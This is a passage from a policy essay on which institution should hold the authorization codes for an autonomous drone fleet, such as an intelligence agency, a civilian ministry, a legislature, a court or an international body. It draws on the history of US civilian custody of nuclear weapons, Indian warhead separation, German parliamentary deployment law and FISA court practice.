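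The KGB example counts more heavily against giving the keys to a general security service than against giving them to an agency that only makes and breaks codes, because the KGB had troops, informers throughout the army and control of the president's bodyguards. Russia's leaders also saw the danger of combining these powers. Boris Yeltsin broke the KGB into several agencies. Vladimir Putin later recombined some of them, but he kept the leaders' bodyguards and telephone lines in a separate service that answers to him. This separation protects a president from the intelligence agencies, but it does not stop him from abusing his own power.

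Even a narrow code-making agency can control a leader's communications, as the KGB did at Foros. Ambinder writes that the NSA creates secure communication channels for the entire US government. If the NSA also held the drone codes, a disloyal director might be able to both cut off the president and command the fleet. A government that gives the codes to such an agency should have another organization run its leaders' telephones.

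### Checks on the agency

The most obvious remedy is to let the agency make the codes while another institution decides when to release them. The director would lose his lawful power to start or ground the fleet, but he could still use any copy he has kept. Witnesses would help, because they might notice somebody copying a key. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, uses its master signing key in filmed ceremonies attended by outside volunteers, and a government could generate drone keys similarly. But witnesses could not tell by watching whether the generator was predictable, so an outside team would have to design or test it. That team would need nearly the same skill that made the agency an attractive choice, and in many countries the only people who have it work for the agency.

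Legislative committees can question the director in private and cut his budget. The US Congress created its two intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigators learned that telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams for about thirty years. But secrecy rules can stop members from telling voters what they know. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so. The public learned about the collection from Snowden three months later. A committee that discovered a copied drone key could press the government in private, but that would take time, and the Soviet coup plotters cut Gorbachev off in an afternoon.

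An inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from inside, has closer access to the machines and logs. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress about a dozen cases over ten years in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance systems, some of them to spy on partners. Several cases were discovered only because the employee confessed, so an employee who copied a key and kept quiet might escape notice. An inspector who suspected the director would depend on records kept by the director's staff. A president can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did at more than a dozen other agencies in January 2025.

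## Keys held by a civilian department

An ordinary civilian department could hold the authorization codes and would operate less secretly than an intelligence agency. Parliament can question its minister in public, and voters can remove the government that appointed him. The country with 600 drones might give the codes to its energy ministry and leave the drones, fuel and mechanics with the air force. A general who wanted to seize the capital would then need help from an official he can't promote, transfer or court-martial. The minister couldn't use the fleet alone either, as long as his code only unlocks the motors and the drones take their orders from the air force.

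The United States tried this with nuclear weapons from the beginning of 1947 to 1967. Byron Miller wrote in 1948 that some supporters of the law behind this arrangement feared the armed forces "would not be adequately responsive to the public will". Others wanted to keep generals away from the bomb, or thought scientists would not work for them.

### Truman refuses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the making and keeping of nuclear weapons to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five full-time civilians. Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission, and it gave the military a liaison committee instead. The Act also let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces without a vote in Congress. Every later transfer rested on that clause or on its 1954 replacement.

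In 1978 the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) compiled a *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, since declassified with many numbers blacked out. It describes a meeting in April 1947 at which David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, shocked President Truman by telling him that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team ready to assemble them.

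That November General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, asked for "actual custody of the completed weapons" so that the services could use them at any moment. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The services reasonably replied that they could hardly rely on a weapon they had never handled.

General Kenneth Nichols made the military case most fully in a 1948 memorandum. He wanted one chain of authority from the president down to the fighting units, because a job "controlled by two masters" could fail through confusion about who had to do what. By his account, a loyal civilian custodian could paralyze a force just by misunderstanding a message.

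The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin on 24 June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States under the control of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. On 21 July James Forrestal, the defense secretary, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, and three days later he announced that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In his written reply he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. He had told Forrestal that he might reconsider, perhaps after the autumn elections.

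The practical reasons for civilian custody soon ceased to apply because the military learned the work. By 1950 the AEC had eleven people at Site Baker, one of the storage depots, alongside about 500 military staff, some 200 of them guards, and had no plan to replace them with its own employees. Eleven civilians could not have stopped the garrison from taking the bombs, so their custody was more a legal barrier than a physical one.

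### The bombs move to the military

Bombs of that period could not explode until the crew inserted a capsule of plutonium or uranium into the casing, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could hand over casings without handing over working weapons. In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 casings for training. After the Korean War began later that month, he let it store others in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In a crisis, the United States would then have to fly out only the small capsules.

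The first capsules followed within a year. In the spring of 1951, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Truman for a few complete weapons to keep on Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard about the request and telephoned the White House. Truman invited him over on the afternoon of 6 April but had already decided to approve it. Dean called the decision the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve", according to a paper that Belk (1961) forwarded to President Kennedy's national security adviser with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

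In June 1953 President Eisenhower let the military have nuclear capsules to match the bomb casings it kept in places where the United States alone could decide to use them, such as Guam and its aircraft carriers. In 1954 the military received clearance to keep complete weapons in Britain, and that December Eisenhower approved spreading weapons among bases at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs had argued that enemy action and broken communications would delay any weapon that had to be moved after a war began. They also expected to use most of their weapons in the first few days, and a scattered stockpile was harder for the Soviet Union to destroy.

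The published figures come from several documents and don't all measure the same thing, but the direction is plain.

| Date | Share in military custody | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | None, apart from short loans for training | Pentagon history |
| Early 1953 | A few dozen of about 1,000 weapons | Wellerstein |
| December 1954 | 19% of capsules (authorized) | Pentagon history |
| July 1955 | 40% of capsules (planned) | Pentagon history |
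| July 1956 | 36% of capsules (planned) | Pentagon history |
| Early 1959 | About 82% of weapons | Pentagon history |
| Fiscal 1960–61 | More than 90% | Belk |
| Fiscal 1966 | About 94% (authorized) | Pentagon history |
| 1967 | All finished weapons | Pentagon history |

The 1953 figure is from the historian Alex Wellerstein's essay *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012). The planned figure for 1956 may be too low, since by June 1955 the Joint Chiefs were asking to disperse about three-quarters of the stockpile. The totals are also uncertain. For 1959, the Pentagon history gives 12,305 weapons and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 15,468.

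### The drill of June 1955

The AEC kept custody of the largest bombs the longest. In August 1955 Eisenhower let the military disperse hydrogen bombs among its bases but ordered that any weapon above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, stay in AEC custody wherever it was deployed. Small teams of AEC civilians therefore moved onto air bases and ships to look after single parts of the weapons, and they relied mostly on military networks to reach their headquarters.

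A practice alert in June 1955 exposed delays in releasing weapons held by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Department of Defense (1956) and the AEC's chairman wrote jointly to Eisenhower that the delays had occurred even with every official at his desk and nobody attacking. They asked him to make the transfer of weapons automatic in an emergency, but stressed that receiving a weapon did not mean having permission to use it. Eisenhower agreed on 4 April 1956, though he also gave the forces defending American airspace advance permission to use theirs.

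The 1956 *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons*, between the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Department of Defense, set out how AEC custodians would hand weapons over to the military. One of seven senior commanders, or a superior, would confirm an attack on the United States, its forces or its allies. The officer in charge at each depot would sign a one-sentence certificate and add a code word already held by the senior commanders and the AEC custodians. The custodian would then immediately hand over every finished weapon, and someone would report to the president that the transfer had begun.

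The head of continental air defence could trigger the transfer of the whole civilian stockpile to the military without a code word, by declaring an alert, because the Pentagon thought a code word would slow him down. A false alarm could therefore have put the stockpile in military hands, at least until the alert ended. The AEC's custodians still held the weapons on ordinary days, but they had lost the power to refuse a transfer, and their job in an emergency was to check a password that the generals had.

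Later in 1956 the AEC stopped posting civilian custodians aboard warships too. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, had complained that even a well-disguised AEC employee might tip off an enemy that a ship carried nuclear weapons. The ship's captain became the AEC's custodian instead, which made him responsible for controlling his own access to the weapons. Air base commanders got the same role. In 1959 Eisenhower transferred all the dispersed weapons, including the largest, to the military outright.

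The Atomic Energy Commission itself asked to give up custody of its remaining nuclear weapons. In July 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote that transferring the last few percent to the Defense Department would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson approved the transfer in February 1967. By then many warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, where a civilian custodian would have had to release them to the crew before a launch that might be minutes away.

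Wellerstein says civilian custody ended through many small decisions, which he attributes to the Soviet threat, AEC commissioners who fought for it less hard than Lilienthal had, and weapons whose nuclear capsules could no longer be removed. He adds that engineers could have kept the parts separable if the government had cared enough about custody, so the designs that made civilian custody impractical were partly a result of the drift away from it.

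In *Guarding the guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver treats the dispute as a case of a wider problem. A nuclear force must always work when the president orders it to and must never work otherwise. Civilians can keep the weapons themselves, which helps prevent unauthorized use, or trust officers to follow rules, which helps ensure the weapons work when ordered. Civilians tend to let officers decide where to put weapons and how ready to keep them, because these seem like operational questions, but in this dispute those decisions determined who had the bombs.

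It's harder to say what the 20 years of civilian custody achieved. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to the bomb than Truman's and Lilienthal's could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. The episode is good evidence of how civilian custody erodes, but almost none of whether it stops a coup, because no American general attempted one in those years.

### India's separated weapons

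India kept its warheads unassembled for longer. Outside analysts generally describe a peacetime arrangement in which the Department of Atomic Energy stores the plutonium cores, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) stores the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces hold the missiles and aircraft. Ashley Tellis, an American scholar of Indian strategy, called this a "force-in-being" in 2001. The government has not published the details, so the description rests on official hints and interviews.

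The scientists and soldiers would bring the parts together if the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, decided that they should. An air force officer who wanted a nuclear weapon would need accomplices in two scientific organisations, and a scientist would need one in the air force. The atomic energy department answers to the prime minister, and DRDO belongs to the defence ministry, so the arrangement separates the weapons from the armed services but not from the head of government.

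India could accept the delay because it promised in its 2003 doctrine not to use nuclear weapons first. It planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which could take hours or days. American commanders in the 1950s expected to fire most of their weapons in the opening days of a war, so they could not have accepted such a wait.

India's hardware has since begun to change. In January 2015 India first launched its long-range Agni-V missile from a canister, a sealed tube that protects the missile and lets a crew fire it quickly. Opening the tube to fit a warhead would lose much of that speed, so armies with such missiles tend to keep the warhead attached. The nuclear-powered submarine INS Arihant completed what the government called its first deterrence patrol in 2018, and a second submarine, INS Arighaat, entered service in 2024. To be able to fire nuclear weapons on patrol, a submarine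 must leave port with the plutonium already in its warheads, so the plutonium can't stay in a laboratory until it is needed.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in 2024 that these steps suggest India may be starting to mate some warheads with their launchers in peacetime. Outsiders don't know whether it has. If it has, India must rely on coded locks and crew procedures to prevent unauthorized use of those weapons, rather than on keeping warheads and launchers apart. India has not dropped its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so the pressure to mate them came from its choice of missiles and submarines, as Wellerstein's point about American bomb designs would suggest.

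### What the Energy Department still does

Civilians kept a large part of American nuclear weapons work after 1967. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's share, and *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Defense Department's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes how the two departments now divide the work under a 1983 agreement. An agency inside the Energy Department designs and builds the weapons, transports them to and from the military, and dismantles them when they are retired. The Defense Department has custody for most of the time in between. The two departments share responsibility for safety, security and control.

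The Energy Department can't withhold a weapon from a bomber crew, but it greatly influences what the crew can do with it. Each modern warhead has at least two independent switches that block the electricity needed to detonate it. One lets the electricity through only after a person enters a particular pattern of signals, which the designers don't allow the weapon to store. A commander in the field can't change this, because the people who could redesign the warhead work for another department.

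A government could divide control of its drones in the same way. A civilian ministry would design the code check and sign the software, and the air force would hold the codes. The ministry could stop a general from distributing a version of the software that ignored the codes or let drones fire on people inside the country, but it couldn't stop an attack that the air force had decided on.

### Which weaknesses remain when the key is a number

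Several of the pressures that moved the bombs don't apply to codes. A bomb has to be near its aircraft, but a ministry can keep its vault in the capital and send a code to a border airfield in under a second. The air force can train with practice codes that unlock only training drones. Even if builders seal a drone's parts together, as they did with warheads, they can still make it check a signature.

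The lesson of the 1955 drill applies here too, because the delays it exposed were in authorization and notification. An air force that loses twenty minutes in an exercise because the ministry's duty officer didn't understand the call will take that result to the head of government, and it will have a good case. Some codes would have to stay at the airfield anyway because of enemy jamming, and the air force could ask for more after each bad exercise, much as the Joint Chiefs asked for more bombs.

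Custody of codes could also drift to the military faster than custody of nuclear weapons did, and the drift could be harder to reverse. Moving most of the American stockpile took years of presidential directives, each setting the number of weapons to move, and the military had to build places to store them, but copying a key takes seconds. Under the 1956 agreement, the military had to return the weapons when an emergency ended, and the AEC could have counted them. A ministry that lent out its master key could never be sure it had every copy back, so it would have to change the key in every drone.

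A ministry can issue a code that unlocks 50 drones over one valley for twelve hours. The Atomic Energy Commission could not put such limits on the use of a nuclear bomb. If the air force receives only codes like these, it can fight a battle without gaining permanent control of the fleet, provided that the ministry keeps the master key that generates the codes and the drones have reliable clocks.

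A ministry should find it easier to keep the software signing key than the release codes, because air forces rarely need new software within minutes. In wartime they may need it within days, as an enemy finds new ways to jam or deceive the drones, so the ministry would still need engineers who can check an update overnight. If checks take three weeks, officers will ask for the signing key as well.

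The department's other weakness is that the president appoints both the energy secretary and the defense secretary and can dismiss either. Adding a second civilian department doesn't change this. When the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones in 1993, it planned to split each decryption key between two civilian agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch.

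The Atomic Energy Commission's partial independence did not give it the power to block a transfer of nuclear weapons to the military in 1951. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so Truman could not have dismissed the chairman, Gordon Dean, merely for objecting. But the same Act let Truman order the transfer. A president planning to stay in office unlawfully could use a similar clause to take drone codes from a reluctant department and give them to a willing general. To prevent that, the law would have to require someone outside the executive branch to approve any transfer of the codes.

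## Keys held by a legislature or the courts

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that his main fear about fully autonomous weapons was having too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggested that as AI systems grow more powerful, governments may need more direct and immediate oversight, "perhaps involving branches of government other than the executive".

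Amodei wants democracies to have autonomous weapons to use against autocracies, but he doesn't name a branch of government or say whether it would hold the codes. He thinks existing law may not be enough, because tools that need so few operators could get around safeguards such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of American soldiers as police.

The best argument for giving the codes to a legislature or a court is that in most systems their members don't depend on the head of government to stay in office. An American president can dismiss a general from his post, an intelligence director or an energy secretary, but not a senator or a federal judge, who serves for life unless Congress removes him. In a parliamentary system, parliament can remove the prime minister. If the country with 600 drones gave its codes to parliament, a prime minister planning to ignore an election would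 have to ask for them from people he couldn't dismiss.

Legislatures and courts are less independent of the executive in practice than on paper. A prime minister usually leads the largest party and may influence who stands for it at the next election, and presidents appoint judges. But a leader can replace a minister almost immediately, while packing a court or purging a party takes months or years.

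### A committee of fourteen

The most detailed plan to give legislators a say over particular weapons concerns nuclear arms. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. Jeremy Stone (1984), the director of the Federation of American Scientists, accepted that power in *Common Ground* for answering a nuclear attack, but not for starting a nuclear war during a conventional one that Congress had never declared. He argued that no conventional war is lost in minutes and that the army would need hours to release its nuclear weapons in Europe, so a president had time to consult people who didn't work for him.

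Stone revived a bill that the Federation had drafted in 1975. It would require the president to win a majority vote from a 14-member committee made up of the leaders of both parties in each house, plus the chairman and ranking member of five committees dealing with defence, foreign affairs and atomic energy. Each party would normally hold seven seats, so even a president with his whole party behind him would need at least one vote from the other side.

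Because the president needs eight votes, absences could also block approval. If each member had an 80 percent chance of being reachable when the president asks, and all 14 supported him, he would get eight votes about 99 percent of the time. If only eight supported him, all of them would have to be reachable, and his chance would fall to about 17 percent. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, but a committee that holds drone codes would clearly need deputies.

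Stone's committee could answer a request for a strike but could not propose one. Before passing on the president's order, the defense secretary would have to ask the secretary of state whether the committee had approved it. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so enforcement relied on their oaths. With a drone fleet, the committee could hold its own signing key and the drones could reject any order it had not signed, so enforcement would not depend on cabinet secretaries.

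The Pentagon's general counsel rejected the plan in August 1984, saying it would probably weaken deterrence. Stone replied that the committee could meet in secret, so an enemy would still have to fear a sudden strike. He also expected opposition from the left, where many people thought Congress's approval would make first use look respectable. This is a serious worry for drones, since a committee that approves every request makes whatever the fleet does next look legitimate.

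### The Chadha problem

Stone's plan appeared a year after a Supreme Court ruling that made it much harder to carry out. In 1975 the House of Representatives, using a power that Congress had written into immigration law, voted by itself to overrule the immigration authorities' decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The Court struck down this "legislative veto" by seven votes to two in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It held that when Congress changes the legal position of people outside Congress, both houses must pass the measure and the president must be able to sign or veto it. The vote by 14 members in Stone's plan meets neither condition.

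Stone answered that the Court had been thinking of ordinary regulations, which Congress can change in its own time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Consultation on First Use* (1984) reports that Raoul Berger, a well-known constitutional scholar, supported Stone's legal argument. The Federation's *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) records a conference of lawyers who could not agree.

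Allan Ides, a law professor, said that the committee had no veto, because a veto takes back power that Congress has given away, whereas here Congress would ban first use by an ordinary law and the committee could lift the ban if the president asked. William Banks added that a president who didn't like the committee's permission could decline to use it, which amounted to a veto of his own. But Banks conceded that bypassing the two full houses was a harder problem. Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, thought that *Chadha* didn't reach war powers, because the Court had based its reasoning on domestic statutes that set standards and that judges can enforce. Stephen Carter of Yale disagreed, arguing that fourteen members, whatever their standing, "simply are not the Congress of the United States", and that if they had time to meet, Congress might too.

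A later case favours Carter. Congress had given a review board of nine of its members a veto over the authority that runs Washington's airports, and the Supreme Court struck this down in 1991. The Court reasoned that agents of Congress couldn't exercise the power if it was executive, and had to go through both houses and the president if it was legislative. Ides's distinction between lifting a ban and vetoing a decision matters little under that reasoning. Tiefer's point about war still stands because no court has tested it, but a government would take a large risk by building a fleet that depended on it.

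The Constitution also makes the president commander in chief. John Norton Moore of the University of Virginia thought that a committee ruling on weapons during a battle would be part of the chain of command, which the Constitution reserves to the president. He doubted that Congress could even ban first use by statute. Ides replied that Congress can refuse to buy a weapon, so it can also attach conditions when it supplies one. His argument looks stronger for autonomous forces, because Congress could pay only for drones that stay grounded without a code, and the president would command the force as Congress had built it.

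Moore's practical warning was that a president might decide the law was unconstitutional, fire anyway, and then face impeachment while the enemy was choosing its reply. With a lock, the president would have to win in court or find somebody to remove it before launching. The lock would make a coup harder, but if the law really were unconstitutional, it would also keep a lawful order from reaching the fleet until the courts had ruled.

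### Permission that runs out

Congress avoids the *Chadha* problem if it acts as a whole. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in January 2025 would forbid spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Senator Markey's office (2025) published the same rule as an amendment, based on Congress's exclusive power to declare war. *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First* (1988), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, had argued against letting "a solitary person or a small committee" put the whole nation at risk.

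Congress has shown little interest in this role. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment to restrict presidential first use of nuclear weapons. When a committee took up the subject again in November 2017, for the first time in more than forty years, its members couldn't agree on what to do, according to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*. Markey's bill to restrict first use was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act on AI, and drone makers won't wait for it. Any law limiting the president would also need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that a presidential candidate could get around this by promising to share the power and, once elected,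 offering Congress the law himself.

If Congress did pass such a law, it would have to choose whether permission lasts until Congress revokes it or expires on its own. Revoking it is difficult. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 allowed the two houses to order troops home without the president's signature, but *Chadha* cast doubt on that clause, and Congress has since used measures that the president can veto. President Trump vetoed one on the war in Yemen in 2019 and one on hostilities with Iran in 2020, and the Senate failed to override him both times. If every senator votes, a president needs only 34 of the 100 to sustain a veto and keep using the fleet.

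Congress could pass a law that releases codes for 90 days in a named region. When the codes expired, the president would need a majority in both houses to get new ones, so Congress wouldn't have to act to end the operation. The War Powers Resolution already sets a 60-day limit on undeclared hostilities, but its effect depends on how lawyers interpret it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the limit by arguing that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities". Expired codes would ground drones however lawyers defined that word, provided that the president didn't also control the software.

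The drawback is that a party could block renewal to win concessions on another issue. In the autumn of 2025 a budget dispute closed much of the American government for 43 days, and air traffic controllers went unpaid. Legislators willing to accept that might well let drone codes lapse in a dispute over health insurance, and an enemy could read the expiry date in the statute. Congress could reduce this danger by renewing codes months before they ran out, and by letting forces respond to an attack on national territory without a renewal.

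### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany has required parliament's consent to military deployments for three decades, and the system works. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the elected lower house, before it sends armed forces into action. Under a 2005 law, the government submits a request stating the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but may not amend it. Small, low-risk missions are approved automatically after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members ask for a debate. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later without the chancellor's signature.

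The law has an exception for imminent danger. The government may act before the Bundestag approves if a deployment can't wait, or if a public debate would endanger the people whom soldiers are trying to rescue. It must keep the Bundestag informed, ask for approval without delay, and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

A rescue in Libya tested this exception. In February 2011 two German military aircraft carrying armed paratroopers landed at Nafurah and flew out 132 people. The government never asked the Bundestag for approval, and the Greens sued. The Constitutional Court ruled in September 2015 that the rescue had been an armed deployment even though nobody fired a shot. It also ruled that judges may fully review a government's claim of imminent danger. But the Greens lost, because the operation was over before the Bundestag could have voted. The Court held that in such a case the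 government only has to inform the Bundestag promptly and in detail.

This gap is wide for a drone fleet, because an operation that begins and ends in an afternoon never comes to a vote, and autonomous forces would make such operations more common. If codes enforced the German rule, the government would need its own emergency code, and the limits on that code would matter more than the vote.

The definition of a deployment may need to change too. The 2005 law applies when soldiers are taking part in an armed operation, and the government's request has to give a maximum number of soldiers. Someone in uniform would presumably launch the drones, so the law would probably still apply. But a limit of 50 soldiers means little if each can launch a thousand drones, so the request would have to give a maximum number of drones as well.

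The Bundestag has never rejected a government's request to deploy troops, partly because governments sound out the parties first and don't submit requests that would fail, and partly because a chancellor has so much power over his own majority. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on sending troops to the campaign in Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government, so members of his coalition who opposed the deployment could stop it only by bringing him down. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. The episode counts against the idea that legislators are independent of the head of government, although Schröder had to risk his office to get his way.

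German constitutional law also covers the two situations that most worry a designer of codes. If the government uses soldiers against armed insurgents at home, either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, can demand that it stop. If an attack keeps the Bundestag from meeting, a Joint Committee of 48 members can take its place. Two-thirds are Bundestag members who aren't ministers, chosen in proportion to party strength, and the rest come from the Bundesrat. The committee resembles Stone's, but it doesn't have a *Chadha* problem because the constitution itself creates it. Germany has never needed the committee in an emergency, so nobody knows how well it would work.

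### Judges and drone strikes

Forethought suggested a court that could veto unlawful orders to a swarm. American judges have already considered a similar court, and some of them did not want the role.

In 2010, newspapers reported that Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American cleric in Yemen, was on a list of government targets. His father asked a federal court to stop the government from killing him unless he posed an imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case, holding that the father had no standing to sue for an adult son and that the Constitution leaves such military decisions to the president and Congress. Bates, who also presided over the court that approves secret wiretaps, admitted that the result was unsettling. Officials needed a judge's permission to eavesdrop on an American abroad but apparently not to kill him. An American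 drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011.

The idea of a "drone court" gained support in February 2013, when Senator Dianne Feinstein said the intelligence committee would look at a court modelled on the one for wiretaps. James Robertson, a retired judge who had sat on the wiretap court, argued against it in the Washington Post. American courts settle disputes between opposing sides, he wrote, and a judge who approved a strike after hearing only the government would be giving it advice. Jeh Johnson, who had just stepped down as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, pointed out that commanders reconsider whether a threat is imminent until the last moment, so a judge's approval could be out of date before the aircraft arrived.

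These are good objections to judges choosing targets abroad, but they carry less weight when the question is whether a government may fly armed machines over its own cities. American judges do rule on the use of the military at home, in cases with real parties. In June 2025, President Trump put California's National Guard under federal control and sent troops to Los Angeles, and the state sued. Judge Charles Breyer ruled against the government five days after Trump's order, but an appeals court suspended his ruling within hours. In September, after a trial, Breyer found that the government had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by using soldiers for police work.

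The Los Angeles case suggests how a court holding the codes might behave. Judge Breyer ruled quickly enough to matter, but his order had no effect during the appeal. If a trial judge could cancel the drones' codes, the fleet would be grounded at once and the government would have to hurry to appeal. But one mistaken judge could also ground the fleet in an emergency. A law could give the power to a panel of three judges, provide for a same-day appeal, and specify whether the codes work until the appeal is decided.

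Such a law would also have to name the people who can bring a case, because a judge can't veto an order that nobody challenges in court. Al-Aulaqi's father had no standing, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance couldn't sue, because they couldn't prove that anyone was listening to them. The opposition leader, state governors and the officers who receive the order would be sensible choices.

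### Act first, apply within days

The wiretap court, officially the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, consists of 11 federal judges chosen by the chief justice. A 1978 law created it to approve surveillance of suspected foreign spies and terrorists. If the attorney general decides a case can't wait, he can start listening at once, but he has to notify a judge when he does and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops, and the government generally can't use what it has learned as evidence.

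A similar rule for drones would let the executive release an emergency code and notify a duty judge at the same time. Seven days would be too long a deadline, because the government can't undo a strike the way it can throw away a recording. A coup might also succeed or fail before the deadline, as the Soviet plot of 1991 failed in three days. The emergency code should therefore expire within hours unless a judge signs a longer one, and it should not authorize operations in the capital.

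The record of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court raises doubts about how much it checks the government. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, according to the Justice Department's reports to Congress. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, responded to critics in 2013 by reporting that, over three months, judges' questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters before them. The court is a stronger check than its rejection rate suggests, but judges can only question what they are shown. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's first campaign, all of which judges had approved. A head of government who wanted the codes to send drones over the capital could likewise give judges misleading evidence of an armed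 uprising.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only the government's side. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2015 by allowing the court to appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to argue against the government in important cases. A court that releases drone codes would need such an advocate on call at all hours.

### Releasing and revoking

A custodian can control the fleet by holding either a code the drones need before they can fly or the power to cancel a code they already have. If the custodian does nothing, the drones stay on the ground under the first arrangement and keep flying under the second.

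Plotters can easily prevent a vote by locking the doors of parliament, cutting its telephones or arresting enough members, and a legislature's power to revoke the codes is then worthless. In December 2024, South Korean legislators had to get past soldiers and police to vote down their president's martial law. If the troops had been drones that needed the assembly's code to act, the plotters would have had to hold a vote themselves and win it. An invader can also prevent a vote by destroying the parliament building, and a rule that requires the legislature to release the codes before forces can act then leaves the country undefended.

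A legislature is well suited to releasing the codes if it does so early and for broad purposes. It debates in public and takes days to decide, and its members answer to voters for large choices, such as whether to fight in a region and with how many machines. It can make those choices in peacetime and attach an expiry date, but it is badly suited to approving single missions. Revoking the codes works where a simple majority is enough, as in Germany, but the president's veto makes revocation a weak tool in the United States.

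Courts are well suited to refusing authorization, because judges already rule on whether orders are lawful. They wait for someone to bring a case, so they could cancel a code when an officer or a governor showed them a plainly illegal order. Requiring their approval in advance makes sense mainly at home, where police already ask judges for warrants. Armed drones could then fly abroad on the legislature's standing authorization, while armed flights over the country's own territory would also need a judge's signature, except under the short emergency code. No government has tried this arrangement. It also assumes that the drones can reliably tell where they are, and an enemy could mislead them by faking satellite navigation signals.

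### Leaks, parties and expertise

Executive officials usually object first that legislators leak, which they sometimes do. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unclassified draft report. But Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Federation's conference that the intelligence committees had grown steadily better at handling secrets. The executive has let secrets out too. In March 2025 the White House national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a group chat in which the defense secretary then posted the timing of strikes on Yemen. A legislature that approves a region and a number of drones would have less to leak, because it wouldn't need to know the targets or the hour.

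Partisanship is a harder problem. Frye thought legislators would resist groupthink better than a president's staff because they have their own voters, but he admitted that they might push a president towards war. When Kennedy told congressional leaders about his naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, several protested that it was too weak. In a coup, the main danger is a majority that puts its leader above the law. Stone's paired seats protect against that because the president always needs the agreement of someone from the other party, but the same rule lets a stubborn opposition block a lawful defence.

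Lack of military expertise is a weak objection to giving legislators or judges the keys, because they wouldn't decide how to fight. Ides pointed out that Stone's committee would decide whether the situation was serious enough for the president to have the choice, not which weapon to use or how. A judge deciding whether drones may patrol a city during a strike would face an even more familiar question.

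Neither body has much experience guarding keys, though. In 2015, hackers whom German officials later linked to Russian military intelligence stole a large amount of data from the Bundestag's network, and technicians had to rebuild much of the system. A parliament would probably ask the national cryptologic agency to build its signing device and monitor the network, which brings back the risk that the agency keeps a copy of the key.

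## Keys held outside the government: international bodies and private developers

The best argument for an international custodian is that no faction at home can capture it. A president who wants the drone codes can dismiss an energy secretary, pack a court or lock the doors of parliament, but he can't remove the head of an organisation in another country, where his party has no votes and his police have no powers. If the country with 600 drones kept its codes in Geneva, plotters could arrest every official in their own capital and still be unable to launch the fleet.

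No government appears to have given an international body the codes to its own weapons. The nearest precedent is an offer the United States made in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

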